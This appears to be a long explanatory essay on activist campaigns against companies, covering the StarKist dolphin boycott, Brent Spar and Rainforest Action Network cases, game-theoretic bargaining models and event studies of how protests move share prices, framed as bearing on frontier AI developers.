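# When Activist Campaigns Win Concessions from Companies, and What This Predicts for Frontier AI Developers

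## What private politics is and how a campaign works

Private politics is the effort to change a company's conduct by pressuring the company directly rather than through lawmaking or the courts. Environmentalists, unions, churches, civil-rights leaders and animal-rights groups have used it, mostly through boycotts, protests and public criticism, and often against companies with well-known consumer brands. In recent years campaigners have used the same methods against frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Economists, sociologists and management scholars have studied whether such pressure works, and on which companies, since the 1980s.

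In the summer of 2000 Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate, as the refrigerant in its dispensing machines. It called a boycott timed for the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola sponsored, instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban or asking environmental agencies for a new rule. It also offered the public a poster to paste on the machines, showing the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap. Coca-Cola then announced that it would eliminate the gases from its refrigeration by the Athens Olympics of 2004. The Stanford political economist David Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, uses the case to explain private politics, which he describes as strategic competition in which an activist tries to force a company to change its practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement.

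Private politics differs from lobbying and litigation in who makes the decision. A lobbyist has to persuade legislators or regulators, whose rules would bind the company and its rivals. A litigant has to persuade a judge that the company has broken a law. A campaigner in private politics has to get the company's own managers to change what they do, even if it is legal. That can be quicker, but the result is one company's promise, which the company can usually drop later.

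Private and public politics overlap in practice. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, points out that companies often regulate themselves to avoid legislation, that activists turn to companies when legislation has stalled, and that companies use their access to governments to fight back. A company that concedes to a boycott may also have been worried about legislation, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which concern led it to concede.

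### Exit, voice and the two costs

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. For a company, exit means customers buying elsewhere, which costs it money directly.

Most campaigners can do little harm to a company through exit, meaning by taking their business elsewhere. A few thousand people who stop buying from a company with tens of millions of customers make no visible difference, and some campaigners were never customers. The Holmes Report (1992), a public-relations trade magazine, described religious groups that wanted to act against *Playboy* but did not read it, so they boycotted the shops that stocked it. Exit also gives managers little information, because they cannot tell from a fall in sales what the customers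 objected to. Voice, meaning open complaint, requires no buying power, but the complaint has to reach people the company depends on.

In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, the sociologist Brayden King (2011) distinguishes two ways to hurt a company. Market disruption interferes with its ability to gain or use revenue and other resources. Mediated disruption damages its image through third parties, chiefly the news media. A boycott combines the two, since the organisers ask customers to leave and publicise the reason as widely as they can.

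A campaign is an organised effort to make a named company, the target, meet a stated demand. A concession is the target's public agreement to meet all or part of the demand, whether or not it follows through. The concession cost is what the target would lose by doing what the campaign asks. The disruption cost is what the target loses, or expects to lose, from the campaign while it refuses. A company that cared only about money would concede when the disruption cost exceeded the concession cost. Formal models of bargaining start from roughly this rule.

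### One campaign from start to finish: StarKist and the dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna swim beneath schools of dolphins. From the late 1950s, fishing crews found the tuna by following the dolphins and closed a circular net, called a purse seine, around both, drowning many dolphins. The Los Angeles Times reported estimates of 100,000 to 200,000 dolphin deaths a year in *Tuna Canners Pledge Policy to Protect Dolphin* (1990). Activists had been calling for tuna boycotts since the early 1970s without ending the practice.

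Fishing crews killed the dolphins, but shoppers bought their tuna from canners, and three of these (StarKist, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea) sold about 75% of the tuna eaten in the United States. StarKist, owned by the food company H. J. Heinz, was the largest canner in the world. It fits most of Baron's advice to activists on choosing a target, because it was a consumer brand, the harm was visible, and the issue was simple, moral and likely to interest reporters. But Baron also recommends companies whose customers can easily switch, and StarKist's big rivals bought the same kind of tuna. A shopper who objected had to find a tiny brand or give up tuna.

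The demand came from Earth Island Institute, an environmental group in San Francisco that began pressing for an end to purse-seine fishing in 1986, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990*. The campaign's most effective tool was a film. Samuel LaBudde, a biologist, worked as a cook on a Panamanian tuna boat and secretly recorded five hours of footage of the nets in use. An 11-minute version aired in March 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Film Turns Tide for Dolphins at StarKist Tuna* (1990). The film reached millions of people, but the protests that followed were small. On 11 April a coalition of groups called a boycott, and about twenty people picketed offices of Heinz and of Ralston Purina, then the producer of Chicken of the Sea. In September 1989 some fifty demonstrators gathered at the hotel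 where Heinz was holding its shareholder meeting, and one of them interrupted it.

Customers reacted before StarKist did. Erik Bloemendaal, a manager at the company, told the newspaper that executives had begun to take the matter seriously about eighteen months before they changed the policy, so they began some months after the film and the boycott call. They followed consumers' views through focus groups and phone calls, but held back because they did not know where else they would get the fish.

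Jerry Moss, the chairman of A&M Records and a member of Earth Island, had seen the film in June 1989, and in December he had lunch with Anthony O'Reilly, the chairman of Heinz. O'Reilly asked how strong public concern was, and whether environmentalists realised that StarKist was already reducing dolphin deaths. Moss replied that people wanted the dolphins left alone and would pay the extra cost. By this account, Heinz had made up its mind by the new year. StarKist checked its plan with environmental groups ten days before announcing it.

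On 12 April 1990, StarKist promised not to buy, process or sell any tuna caught in association with dolphins, and to put "No harm to dolphins" labels on its cans within three months. Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea made similar pledges within hours. (The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives the date of StarKist's pledge as 22 April, but newspapers had reported it by the 13th.) The database describes the campaign's demand as an end to purse-seine nets. If that was the demand, StarKist conceded only part of it, since crews could still use the nets on tuna that swim without dolphins.

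The companies expected the change to add no more than a few cents to the price of a can, and StarKist's market research suggested that shoppers would accept that. Much of the burden fell on others. The American Tunaboat Association, which represented boat owners who used the big nets, predicted ruin for the US fleet. It also complained that the canners had ignored its progress, as its boats had killed 12,643 porpoises the year before, against a government quota of 20,500. The concession cost, as defined above, includes the burden on others only if it affects the canner through prices or supply.

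The disruption cost is harder to estimate. According to the Holmes Report, StarKist's profits reportedly rose from $115 million before the two-year boycott to $145 million at its end. The USDA Economic Research Service judged it unclear whether the boycott had noticeably affected total sales. The boycott may still have done harm, since profits might have risen faster without it, and Reason's *Sorry, Charley* reported that the canners worried it was slowing sales growth. All three companies named consumers' letters, postcards and petitions as the main reason for the new policy. An executive at Heinz's public-relations agency said that StarKist had wanted to take a leadership role in protecting dolphins. Her job gave her a reason to say so, though it could also be true. Heinz probably feared for a brand that the campaign had tied to a film of dying animals, regardless of that year's sales figures.

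Members of Congress had already introduced bills to require "dolphin safe" or "dolphin unsafe" labels before the canners acted. Earth Island Institute's *Protecting Dolphins from Drowning in Nets* also describes a federal judge who ordered official observers onto US boats and embargoed tuna from certain countries. Danaher and Mark note that Congress passed a labelling law by the end of 1990. StarKist is a good example of private politics, but we can't know what Heinz would have done if no law had been likely.

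The campaign continued after the announcement. Two days later, about a dozen activists protested in southern California and urged shoppers to keep avoiding tuna until labelled cans were on the shelves, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tuna Boycott Not Over Yet, Activists Say* (1990). Their leader said he had heard promises from large corporations before.

### How campaigners choose a threat

The tuna campaigners targeted StarKist's image and its sales at the same time. *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts*, by the communication scholar Chelsea Woods (2019), examines how activists choose what to target. Woods held telephone interviews with one practitioner from each of 21 organisations, including Greenpeace USA, the animal-rights group PETA, the gun-reform group Moms Demand Action and the anti-abortion group Life Decisions International. She also read 473 of the groups' documents and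 613 news articles, covering 60 campaigns against 48 corporations.

The practitioners first ask what the company cares about, looking at its past stands on social issues, its charitable and social programmes, and how it treated earlier activists. They then place it on a scale from "public-driven" companies, which guard their reputation, to "profit-driven" ones, which watch the bottom line. The groups prefer to threaten public-driven companies with public embarrassment. With profit-driven companies, they threaten revenue or go to regulators, legislators and courts. An organiser at 18 Million Rising, an Asian-American advocacy group, contrasted Gap, which had built a name as the most ethical of the fast-fashion companies, with Walmart, whose customers do not come for its ethics. Brand damage could be enough for a campaign against Gap, but would only be a starting point against Walmart.

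Groups then escalate their tactics, starting with reports, petitions and emails, moving on to leaflets and advertising, and then to protests and petition deliveries. Some go on to blockades and other civil disobedience, and some finally turn to legislation or lawsuits, which fall outside private politics as Baron defines it. A PETA representative explained that a group should not use all its tactics at the start, because early agreement is unlikely and it needs room to escalate.

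Nineteen of the 21 said they would rather talk to the company before going public, but only a handful reported that companies respond and agree to meet. Talks mostly start after the public attack begins, and the two can then continue at the same time. A Greenpeace USA campaigner described casting a company as a villain in public while working with it on its policy in private. A campaigner at U.S. Right to Know, a health group, recalled that after years of pressure over chemicals in baby products, Johnson & Johnson responded within an hour of a call from an Associated Press reporter.

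This is good evidence of what campaigners do and believe, but much weaker evidence that they choose the right threat, because Woods did not test whether campaigns with the matching threat won more often. She found her groups through a Google search and referrals, which favours organisations with a public presence. The scale is also somewhat circular. If a company's treatment of earlier activists helps decide its place on the scale, "profit-driven" may partly describe companies that have refused before.

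### Staff, investors, officials, and the other endings

Staff hardly appear in accounts of the tuna campaign, but they appear early in Baron's account of Brent Spar, an oil-storage structure of about 14,500 tons that Shell UK planned in the mid-1990s to sink at sea. Fourteen Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April 1995 and took nine journalists along. German television showed the occupation at length, and within weeks the worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board declared their outrage at the plan. Sales at German Shell stations fell by 20 to 30% in June, so the disruption cost was visible in the company's revenue, unlike at StarKist. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell fuel from the city's vehicles, and the federal economics minister said his ministry would join the boycott. Shell UK gave up the plan the same month.

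Investors can react to a campaign even when customers do not. In 1991 the US restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dismissed its gay and lesbian employees, and activists responded with protests and a boycott. There was no evidence of a drop in sales, yet the share price fell, and shareholders eventually proposed a resolution for a non-discrimination policy.

Targets sometimes refuse activists' demands. In 1982 Jesse Jackson's organisation Operation PUSH demanded that the brewer Anheuser-Busch place 15% of its bank deposits, wholesalerships and purchases with black-owned businesses, in line with black customers' share of its sales, and threatened a boycott under the slogan "Bud is a dud". The company had a minority-hiring record it was proud of and good relations with black leaders in its home city of St. Louis. One of its two black directors followed Jackson from city to city and held his own press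 conferences. The chairman declined to meet Jackson until September 1983, after which Jackson withdrew his criticism.

Companies often do not respond to a campaign. Many clothing retailers ignored the anti-sweatshop campaigns, and Balsiger thinks silence often works because activists concentrate on big companies and on those that show some willingness to respond. He also describes sidestepping, in which a company does something good that nobody had asked for. Wal-Mart, for instance, gave more to conservation programmes when environmental groups criticised it. Sidestepping is not a concession, though a company can present it as one in a press release.

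A concession can provoke a second campaign from the other side. According to The Holmes Report, the retailer Dayton-Hudson ended its support for Planned Parenthood, the family-planning organisation, in response to an anti-abortion boycott, then restored it when hundreds of angry customers cut up their store credit cards.

### How researchers study campaigns

People remember cases like these, but Baron suspects that most boycotts fail. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that don't depend on memorable cases.

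Formal models use mathematics to predict what an activist group and a company would each do if both pursued their own interests; they involve no measurement. Event studies compare a company's stock return around the date of a protest with the return expected from the market's movement. The difference, called the abnormal return, measures how far investors changed their estimate of the company's value. Studies of purchase records measure what shoppers bought before and after a boycott call, which may differ from what they told pollsters. Other researchers compare a company's dealings with politicians before and after a campaign to see whether officials distance themselves from the company.

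Studies that sample boycotts record whether each target conceded and measure which features of the campaign or company are associated with success. They miss companies that change their policies early and so never become targets. Baron illustrates this with the presidential veto. Congress rewrites bills because it expects a veto, so a count of vetoes understates the president's power. Panel studies follow several hundred large firms year by year and measure what changes after a campaign, such as public statements, committees and responses to shareholder proposals. Hiring experiments give jobseekers different information about an employer and measure how willing they are to work there.

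## Models of bargaining between activists and firms

Economists who model private politics start from the rule that a company concedes when the disruption cost exceeds the concession cost. But the company has to decide before it knows how the campaign will go, so it compares the concession cost with the loss it expects. That expected loss depends partly on how likely it thinks the activist is to carry out the threat. A company that would lose $10m from a campaign, but thinks there is only a 20% chance of one, should give up no more than $2m to avoid it.

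### A worked example

In an example invented for this reference, an activist group can run a campaign that would cost a company $5m. Meeting the group's full demand would cost the company either $4m or $20m, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. Meeting part of the demand would cost proportionally less.

| What the group asks for | Cost if the company is low-cost | Cost if it is high-cost | Who concedes | Share of the full demand won, on average |
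|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $4m | $20m | Low-cost only | One half |
| Half | $2m | $10m | Low-cost only | One quarter |
| A quarter | $1m | $5m | Both | One quarter |

(At exactly a quarter the high-cost company doesn't care either way. The group could ask for slightly less to be safe.)

The group does best by asking for everything. Half the time the company gives in and there is no campaign. Otherwise it refuses, the group campaigns, and the company accepts the $5m loss. So the group campaigns only against high-cost companies, and every campaign fails.

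This assumes that campaigning costs the group little. Asking for everything wins an extra quarter of the demand on average, compared with asking for only a quarter, but it leads to a fight half the time. It is therefore worth doing only if a campaign costs the group less than half of what it thinks the full demand is worth. If a campaign cost more than that, the group would ask for a quarter and never have to fight.

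The threat also has to be credible. In this example, a campaign wins the group nothing once the company has refused, because the company has shown that it would rather lose the $5m than concede. But if companies expected the group to back down after a refusal, even the low-cost ones would refuse. The group might also be tempted to return with a smaller demand, since it can infer from a refusal that the company is high-cost. But low-cost companies that foresaw the second offer would turn down the first, and pay $1m instead of $4m. To win anything large, the group has to be known for going ahead with the campaign after a refusal and not lowering its demand.

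*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) explains how a group can acquire that reputation. Activists typically run many campaigns, while most companies face few, so a reputation a group earns against one target can help it against the next. The paper's main example is the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a US environmental group that campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies over tropical timber for eight years, though it was clear early on that the companies were unlikely to change much. A group may also want to campaign for the news coverage, which helps it raise money.

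### Threats that work leave no campaign behind

Suppose the group approaches 100 companies like the one in the example. About 50 meet the full demand without a campaign, and about 50 refuse and go through one. A researcher who collected the campaigns would find that none had succeeded and might conclude that activists have no influence, even though half the companies had met the full demand. If the threat were stronger, with a campaign costing each company $20m, all 100 would concede without one and the researcher would have no campaigns to study.

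This is the selection problem behind Baron's comparison with the presidential veto. A count of campaigns, like a count of vetoes, leaves out threats that worked without being carried out.

RAN's campaign against the sale of old-growth timber includes such a case. After the home-improvement chain Home Depot agreed to phase out the timber, RAN prepared advertisements for its rival Lowe's, designed to appeal to the women who make most decisions about home remodelling. Lowe's agreed before any ran. In a later campaign against financing environmentally damaging projects, Citigroup resisted for three years and JP Morgan Chase for one, while Bank of America conceded immediately. A sample drawn from newspaper reports of protests would include Citigroup but could easily miss Lowe's.

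It is hard to know how many such cases are missing. Woods's interviews are some evidence that quiet threats seldom work, since few of the groups found companies willing to talk before a public attack. But interviews like hers can't identify companies that changed before anyone approached them. Amer and Bonardi complain that research concentrates on how companies react to attacks, though what companies do in anticipation might matter more.

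Activists' choice of targets creates a second bias. If they pick companies that are likely to give in, recorded campaigns will succeed more often than campaigns against average companies would. This makes activists look stronger than they are, while the missing quiet concessions make them look weaker, so a researcher can't correct a raw success rate just by raising it. Baron and Diermeier warned in 2005 that studies of campaign success would have to deal with this, though they knew of no systematic studies at the time. The management scholars Michael Lenox and Charles Eesley later studied the question with a model and data on environmental campaigns.

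### Where the harm comes from

The example assumed that a campaign would cost the company $5m. In a boycott, that loss has to come from thousands of people, each of whom gives up something by joining and makes almost no difference alone. Baron's *Private Politics and Private Policy* (2002) tries to explain why they would join and what the company and the activist then settle on. It uses two games, meaning situations where each party's best move depends on what the others do.

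In the first game, members of the public each have some information about the company's conduct and decide when to boycott and how much. Joining a boycott gives everyone else information, since people who stop buying presumably have a reason. That information is a public good, meaning that others benefit from it without contributing, and people usually leave public goods for someone else to provide. But Baron finds an incentive to join early rather than wait, because early boycotters can bring in others. They can therefore do far more damage to the company than the loss of their own purchases.

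In the second game, the activist and the company bargain to end the boycott. Baron calls the settlement a private policy because the company changes its behavior without a government order. He draws on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two parties take turns making offers and both lose from delay, and on later work about obstinate bargainers, who won't move from their position. In models like Rubinstein's, the side that loses less from waiting gets the better deal. Together, the two games are meant to predict which activist groups will exist, which companies they will target and which issues will attract boycotts.

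The theory depends on people seeing one another boycott and learning from it. That seems right for Shell in 1995, when a mayor and a federal minister publicly joined the boycott and drivers could see empty filling stations. It is less convincing for groceries, because shoppers don't notice what others choose not to buy, so the activist has to supply that information through the press. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) accordingly adds a contest between activist and company for public support, along with a model of the arrangements the two sides set up to govern their conflict afterwards.

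### Choosing the target, the demand, the harm and the reward

Baron and Diermeier give the public a minor role and concentrate on the activist's strategy. In their model, one activist faces one company and moves first, announcing a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The reward might be praise, a seal of approval or a believable promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be a boycott, criticism of individual executives or an effort to turn students against working there. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) avoids the word "boycott" because it has found it too hard to show companies that a campaign has reduced their sales, so it attacks their reputations instead.

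The company then accepts or refuses. It accepts if

profit after conceding + reward ≥ current profit − harm.

A company will concede only if the concession costs it no more than the reward and the harm combined. Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion because the company ends up worse off than if the activist had never appeared, whether or not it concedes.

In this model the activist knows the company's costs but not whether it is responsive or recalcitrant. With probability *p* the company is responsive and follows the inequality. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses on principle. The activist raises its demand until a responsive company is only just willing to accept, so again only recalcitrant companies suffer the harm.

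The activist pays for the reward if the company concedes, and for the harm if it refuses. A threat that works therefore costs nothing to carry out, and threats become a better bargain as the company becomes more likely to concede. Baron and Diermeier work through a case in which the activist's costs rise with the square of the reward and the square of the harm. The best mix is then

reward ÷ harm = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (β ÷ α),

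where α is how expensive rewards are to provide and β is how expensive harm is. If both are equally expensive and the company has an 80% chance of conceding, the reward should be a quarter of the harm. Baron and Diermeier think that rewards are usually the more expensive of the two, because shoppers rarely respond to an activist's endorsement, and this lowers the ratio further. This helps explain why activists attack companies much more often than they praise them.

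Another result is that companies more likely to concede face bigger demands, backed by worse threats. The best targets are companies that are easy to harm and likely to give in, and these need not be the worst offenders. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford for its climate change campaign even though General Motors had shown more opposition to climate measures. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, while General Motors sold cars under nine domestic names, and Ford's chairman was thought to be sympathetic to environmental causes. Other groups were already campaigning against Ford.

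Companies that sell nothing to the public are hard to harm directly, but activists can put pressure on their customers. The Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, so it began with businesses that bought old-growth wood products, including Home Depot, Lowe's and the copy-shop chain Kinko's. After those businesses committed to stop buying them, Boise Cascade agreed to end its old-growth logging.

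### Moving first, and fighting back

A company that expects a campaign can improve its conduct beforehand. In Baron and Diermeier's worked case, if the company can trust the activist not to campaign in return, it needs to make less than half the change the activist would have demanded in a campaign. The activist accepts the smaller change because it is certain and avoids the expense of a campaign. If the company can't trust the activist, it gains nothing by moving early, because the activist will treat the improvement as the new starting point and make the same additional demand. Even an activist that keeps its word can't stop other groups from campaigning.

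When the activist can afford to campaign against only one of two companies, each tries to become the less attractive target by improving its behaviour, which Baron and Diermeier call a race to the top. They claim that each company will change more than a campaign would have required, but their own formulas show it changing less. A company will go only as far as the avoided harm is worth, while a campaign can demand more because it also offers a reward. With an 80% chance of conceding and equally expensive rewards and harm, each company would make four-fifths of the change that a campaign would have won. Two companies doing that still change more in total than one company that concedes to a campaign, so the race has an effect, though a smaller one than they claim.

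Because responsive companies attract bigger demands, a company may also benefit from fighting shareholder resolutions and suing regulators just to look uncooperative. Activism could then make some companies behave worse.

StarKist and Shell both gave in after weeks or months of pressure, but the model so far implies that no campaign succeeds once it has begun. Baron and Diermeier therefore let the company fight back, by informing the public or shoring up its customers' support, which reduces the chance that the campaign will do its full damage. If the activist will press for all it can get after winning, the company always fights, because the demand is so high that conceding is no better than suffering the full harm, and even a small chance of reducing that harm makes resistance worthwhile. Some of these fights end in concessions. If the activist can commit itself to a more modest demand,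 responsive companies concede at once and only recalcitrant ones fight.

Long campaigns may therefore be a sign that the company doesn't trust the activist to stop, as well as a sign that conceding would be expensive. Most of these results assume that the activist carries out its threats and keeps its promises to stand down. RAN's agreements with companies are not enforceable in court, and it has tried without success to get one that is. It relies instead on monitoring companies and being ready to start campaigning again. At Home Depot, trained volunteers walked the aisles to check whether the lumber came from old trees.

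Some activists offer help instead of threats. Baron (2012) models a market in which companies match with either confrontational activists or cooperative ones, who use their expertise to find changes that benefit the company. McDonald's dealt with both kinds around 1990. Under pressure from the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, it agreed to replace its polystyrene sandwich boxes with paper. It also accepted an invitation from Environmental Defense, another environmental group, to discuss its waste. Their joint task force identified 40 steps for reducing that waste. Baron presents the task force as a negotiated alternative to a boycott, though McDonald's might have been less interested in the invitation if other activists hadn't been pressuring it.

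### Reputation over time

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist makes one offer and the company answers it. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, ask what happens when the damage from a campaign lasts. Their game between a company and an activist runs for three periods. In each period, the company can spend money on reducing some social harm, such as pollution or dangerous conditions at a supplier, which tends to improve its reputation. The activist can spend money on a campaign, which tends to damage the company's reputation. The activist wants the company to reduce the harm as much as possible, but makes no demand that the two could settle.

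The result depends on the assumption that each improvement in reputation adds less profit than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $10m with a poor reputation, $20m with a middling one and $25m with a good one. A middling company can gain $5m by improving. If a campaign makes its reputation poor, it can gain $10m by recovering, so it will spend more on reducing the harm. The activist therefore has a reason to damage the company even without getting a concession in return. The company anticipates this, and because it would lose $10m from a fall in reputation but gain only $5m from a rise, it also spends more in the first period to protect itself. *A Dynamic Model of Corporate Campaigns*, a chapter from a book by the same three economists, calls this extra spending self-insurance.

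In this model, the activist campaigns only in the first period. By the third period, the company has no future reputation to protect and spends nothing on improving it, so reputational damage in the second period can't affect its conduct.

In the model, the activist campaigns only if reputation has diminishing returns, meaning that further gains in reputation are worth less to the company. If returns increased instead, the activist would want to improve the company's reputation, because a company with a better reputation would then do more good. Returns may not always diminish, since a company whose appeal rests on being the most ethical in its industry might gain the most from the final improvement in its reputation. In that case, the activist in the model would have no reason to attack it.

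*Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2016) presents a later version of the model that separates criticism from confrontation. The activist uses both to keep the company's reputation in the range where the company has the most reason to improve. Patient or passionate activists rely more on confrontation, and they are more likely to use it on patient companies and on those whose brands depend heavily on good citizenship.

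In these models, a company can cut its pollution because of a campaign without agreeing to anything, so a researcher who records only public agreements would count that campaign as a failure.

Abito and colleagues also ask whether campaigns leave society better off than no regulation at all. Campaigns are more likely to do so when the harm is serious and cheap to reduce, the company cares a lot about its reputation, and the activist is not too passionate. An activist who cares much more about a problem than the public does may push the company to spend more on it than the improvement is worth. In the model, campaigns that only move money from a company to its workers or customers always reduce welfare, partly because a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. Abito and colleagues acknowledge that such campaigns could be beneficial if a dollar is worth more to a poor worker than to a shareholder.

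### Boycotts alongside regulation

These models leave out the government, although companies often worry about activists and legislators at the same time. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds a regulator. The company decides whether and when to regulate itself, the activist decides whether to boycott, and the regulator decides whether to impose a rule.

In Egorov and Harstad's model, when the regulator is inactive, a company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott, and private politics helps activists and hurts companies. When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to keep the government from stepping in, and private politics instead helps companies and hurts activists. Egorov and Harstad also find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. The delay may explain the reversal, because a regulator that hopes the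 company will act on its own has a reason to wait, and the company benefits from the wait.

The model's prediction depends most on whether the regulator would act if the company did nothing, which can be hard to tell in a real case. Bills on tuna labelling were already before Congress when StarKist made its promise. If Heinz, StarKist's owner, was trying to head off a law, the promise failed, because Congress passed one by the end of the year. If Heinz was responding to the boycott, the model's other case applies, and the campaigners got something they might otherwise have had to wait for.

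Egorov and Harstad point out that their predictions fit two patterns. Private politics has grown over time, and activism and self-regulation are more common in the United States while public regulation is more common in Europe. This is weak support, because the United States and Europe differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern, including their courts, unions and party systems. Egorov (2018) argues that boycotts are more likely to work in competitive industries, which is a narrower prediction and would be easier to test. He gives airlines as an example of an industry that is not competitive. When a passenger was dragged off a flight, people announced on Twitter that they would boycott the company, but he observes that such boycotts rarely catch on.

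## What protests and boycotts do to share prices

In the bargaining models, a company gives in when it expects a campaign to cost more than the concession would. Outsiders can't see what managers expect, but they can see the company's share price, which depends on the profits investors expect. If a protest makes investors expect lower profits, the price should fall. Researchers have looked for such falls since the 1980s, and they disagree about whether prices fall at all.

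### How an event study works

An event study needs an estimate of the return, meaning the percentage gain or loss, that a share would have had without the protest. To get one, the researcher takes a stretch of trading days before the protest, usually about a year's worth, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return.

Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market, so a share with a β of 1.2 tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns (actual minus expected) over a chosen set of days, called the event window.

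Suppose activists picket a company whose α is 0.02% and whose β is 1.2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the protest | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.40% | −0.22% |
| Day of the protest | −1.00% | −1.18% | −2.00% | −0.82% |
| Day after | +0.80% | +0.98% | +1.20% | +0.22% |

The share price fell about 0.4% over the three days when it was expected to rise about 0.4%, so the cumulative abnormal return is −0.82%. For a company worth $20bn, that is $164m of market value.

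This figure alone is almost no evidence that the protest moved the share price. If the share's daily return typically differs from its expected return by 1.5 percentage points, random movement over three days typically comes to about 2.6 points, three times the fall in the example. Researchers therefore average over many protests, because the unrelated movements tend to cancel out. With 100 such companies, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.26 points, and an average of −0.82% would be unlikely to arise by chance.

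The usual test divides the average by the amount it would vary by chance, which gives a Z value. In a two-tailed test, which checks for both rises and falls, the average is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A one-tailed test checks only for falls, and Z has to be below −1.64 at the same level.

The researcher also has to choose the window of days over which to measure the price change. Activists often announce a protest days ahead, so a window that opens on the day itself would miss investors who sold early. But a longer window includes more random movement and unrelated news. If the company reports earnings or lays off staff in the same weeks, that may move the price more than the protest did, so careful researchers drop such cases or run the analysis with and without them.

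### Protests against US companies from 1962 to 1990

In 2007 King and the sociologist Sarah Soule published an event study of protests that, by their account, covered a longer period and a wider range of issues than any before it. Protesters mostly complain about things that are already public, and on the standard view of financial markets, share prices already reflect public information. King and Soule argue that a protest can still move a share price because investors learn from it how strongly other people feel. Their example is the nuclear plant that the Long Island Lighting Company wanted to build at Shoreham, New York. The public favoured it at first. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, protesters shifted the debate from energy efficiency to safety, investors lost confidence, costs escalated, and the company gave up the plant.

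Research assistants went through the daily editions of the New York Times and recorded every protest. King and Soule kept those in which more than one person protested in public against a company with traded shares, and counted only the first when activists protested against the same company several times in a month. That left 342 protests over 45 issues, most often labour (67), nuclear safety (38) and discrimination against African Americans (25). King and Soule estimated α and β from the 239 trading days before each window.

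Their main window ran from 20 trading days before the protest to five days after it. They also tried two shorter windows, then repeated all three after removing protests that coincided with other company news.

| Window | Average, all 342 protests | Z value | Average, 274 protests without other news | Z value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% | −3.43 | −0.40% | −1.90 |
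| 5 days before to 5 days after | −0.49% | −3.09 | −0.24% | −2.02 |
| Day before and day of the protest | −0.27% | −1.84 | −0.30% | −1.93 |

King and Soule conclude that protests reduce share prices, and they describe the returns as "slightly smaller" when other news is excluded. But over the 26 days, excluding it shrinks the average fall by more than half. Their table also marks all six results as significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test, although three of the test statistics (−1.84, −1.90 and −1.93) miss the threshold of 1.96. A one-tailed test would have been defensible because they predicted a fall in advance, and all six results would pass it. In the two-tailed test, only the 11-day result is still significant after other news is excluded, and only narrowly.

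Their Z value gives more weight to shares that are easier to predict. A simpler check compares the average with the spread of the returns, which was 8.83 points in the sample they used for their later analysis. With that spread, the full sample's −1.03% is about twice its standard error, and the −0.40% is smaller than its standard error. The paper also reports a second version of each average, built up day by day, in which the −0.40% becomes −0.96%. The two versions would match if every share had a return for every day, and King and Soule don't explain the difference.

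The timing also makes the cause of the fall unclear. In the full sample, about half of the 26-day fall came more than five trading days before the protest. King and Soule attribute early falls to leaked news, which is plausible for a protest that organisers have advertised. But a company already in trouble may attract protesters, and King and Soule found that protesters tended to target large firms with weak cash flow.

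The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dismissed its gay and lesbian staff in 1991. King and Soule report that its shares fell 26% below their expected return that January, and they connect this with the protests. The Wall Street Journal article they cite for the company's policy appeared on 28 February. Some investors may have known about the policy earlier, but a fall 25 times the average fall for protests, a month before the article, probably had other causes as well.

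The best-supported estimate is a small fall in share price, between 0.25% and 1%. For a company worth $10bn, that is $25m to $100m. King and Soule put the fall at about 70% of the one that follows an acquisition announcement, but this comparison uses their larger estimate, from before they accounted for other news.

### Which protests went with larger falls

King and Soule then ran a regression, which estimates how each feature of a protest or company relates to the share's return while holding the other features constant. Other company news and missing financial data cut the sample to 255 protests.

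Returns were about 4 points lower for protests about labour issues, and about 5.6 points lower for protests about consumer issues, than for protests about other matters. The labour protests excluded strikes and other union events. One was a 1986 march in Austin, Minnesota, by 200 school students who left their classes to support striking workers at the food company Hormel. King and Soule think investors pay attention to these issues because a company can't operate without workers and customers, but can often live with the disapproval of environmentalists or churches. The labour result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when they leave out the earliest protests to account for each firm's protest history.

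Returns were also lower when the protest got more news coverage, by 0.1 percentage points for each extra paragraph in the New York Times. The median article had eight paragraphs, which would account for a fall of 0.8 points. The longest had 202, which would imply a fall of 20 points, so the relationship must weaken as articles get longer. The coverage may not have caused the falls, because editors give more space to more serious accusations, and investors might have reacted to those accusations however long the article was.

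Earlier coverage of the company had the opposite effect. Each standard deviation of extra coverage in the newspaper over the previous year made the fall about 1.4 points smaller. King and Soule's explanation is that investors already knew the good and bad points of a much-reported company, so they learned little from a protest. The finding fits their theory that protests work by informing investors, and it suggests that the same protest may lower an obscure company's share price more than a famous one's.

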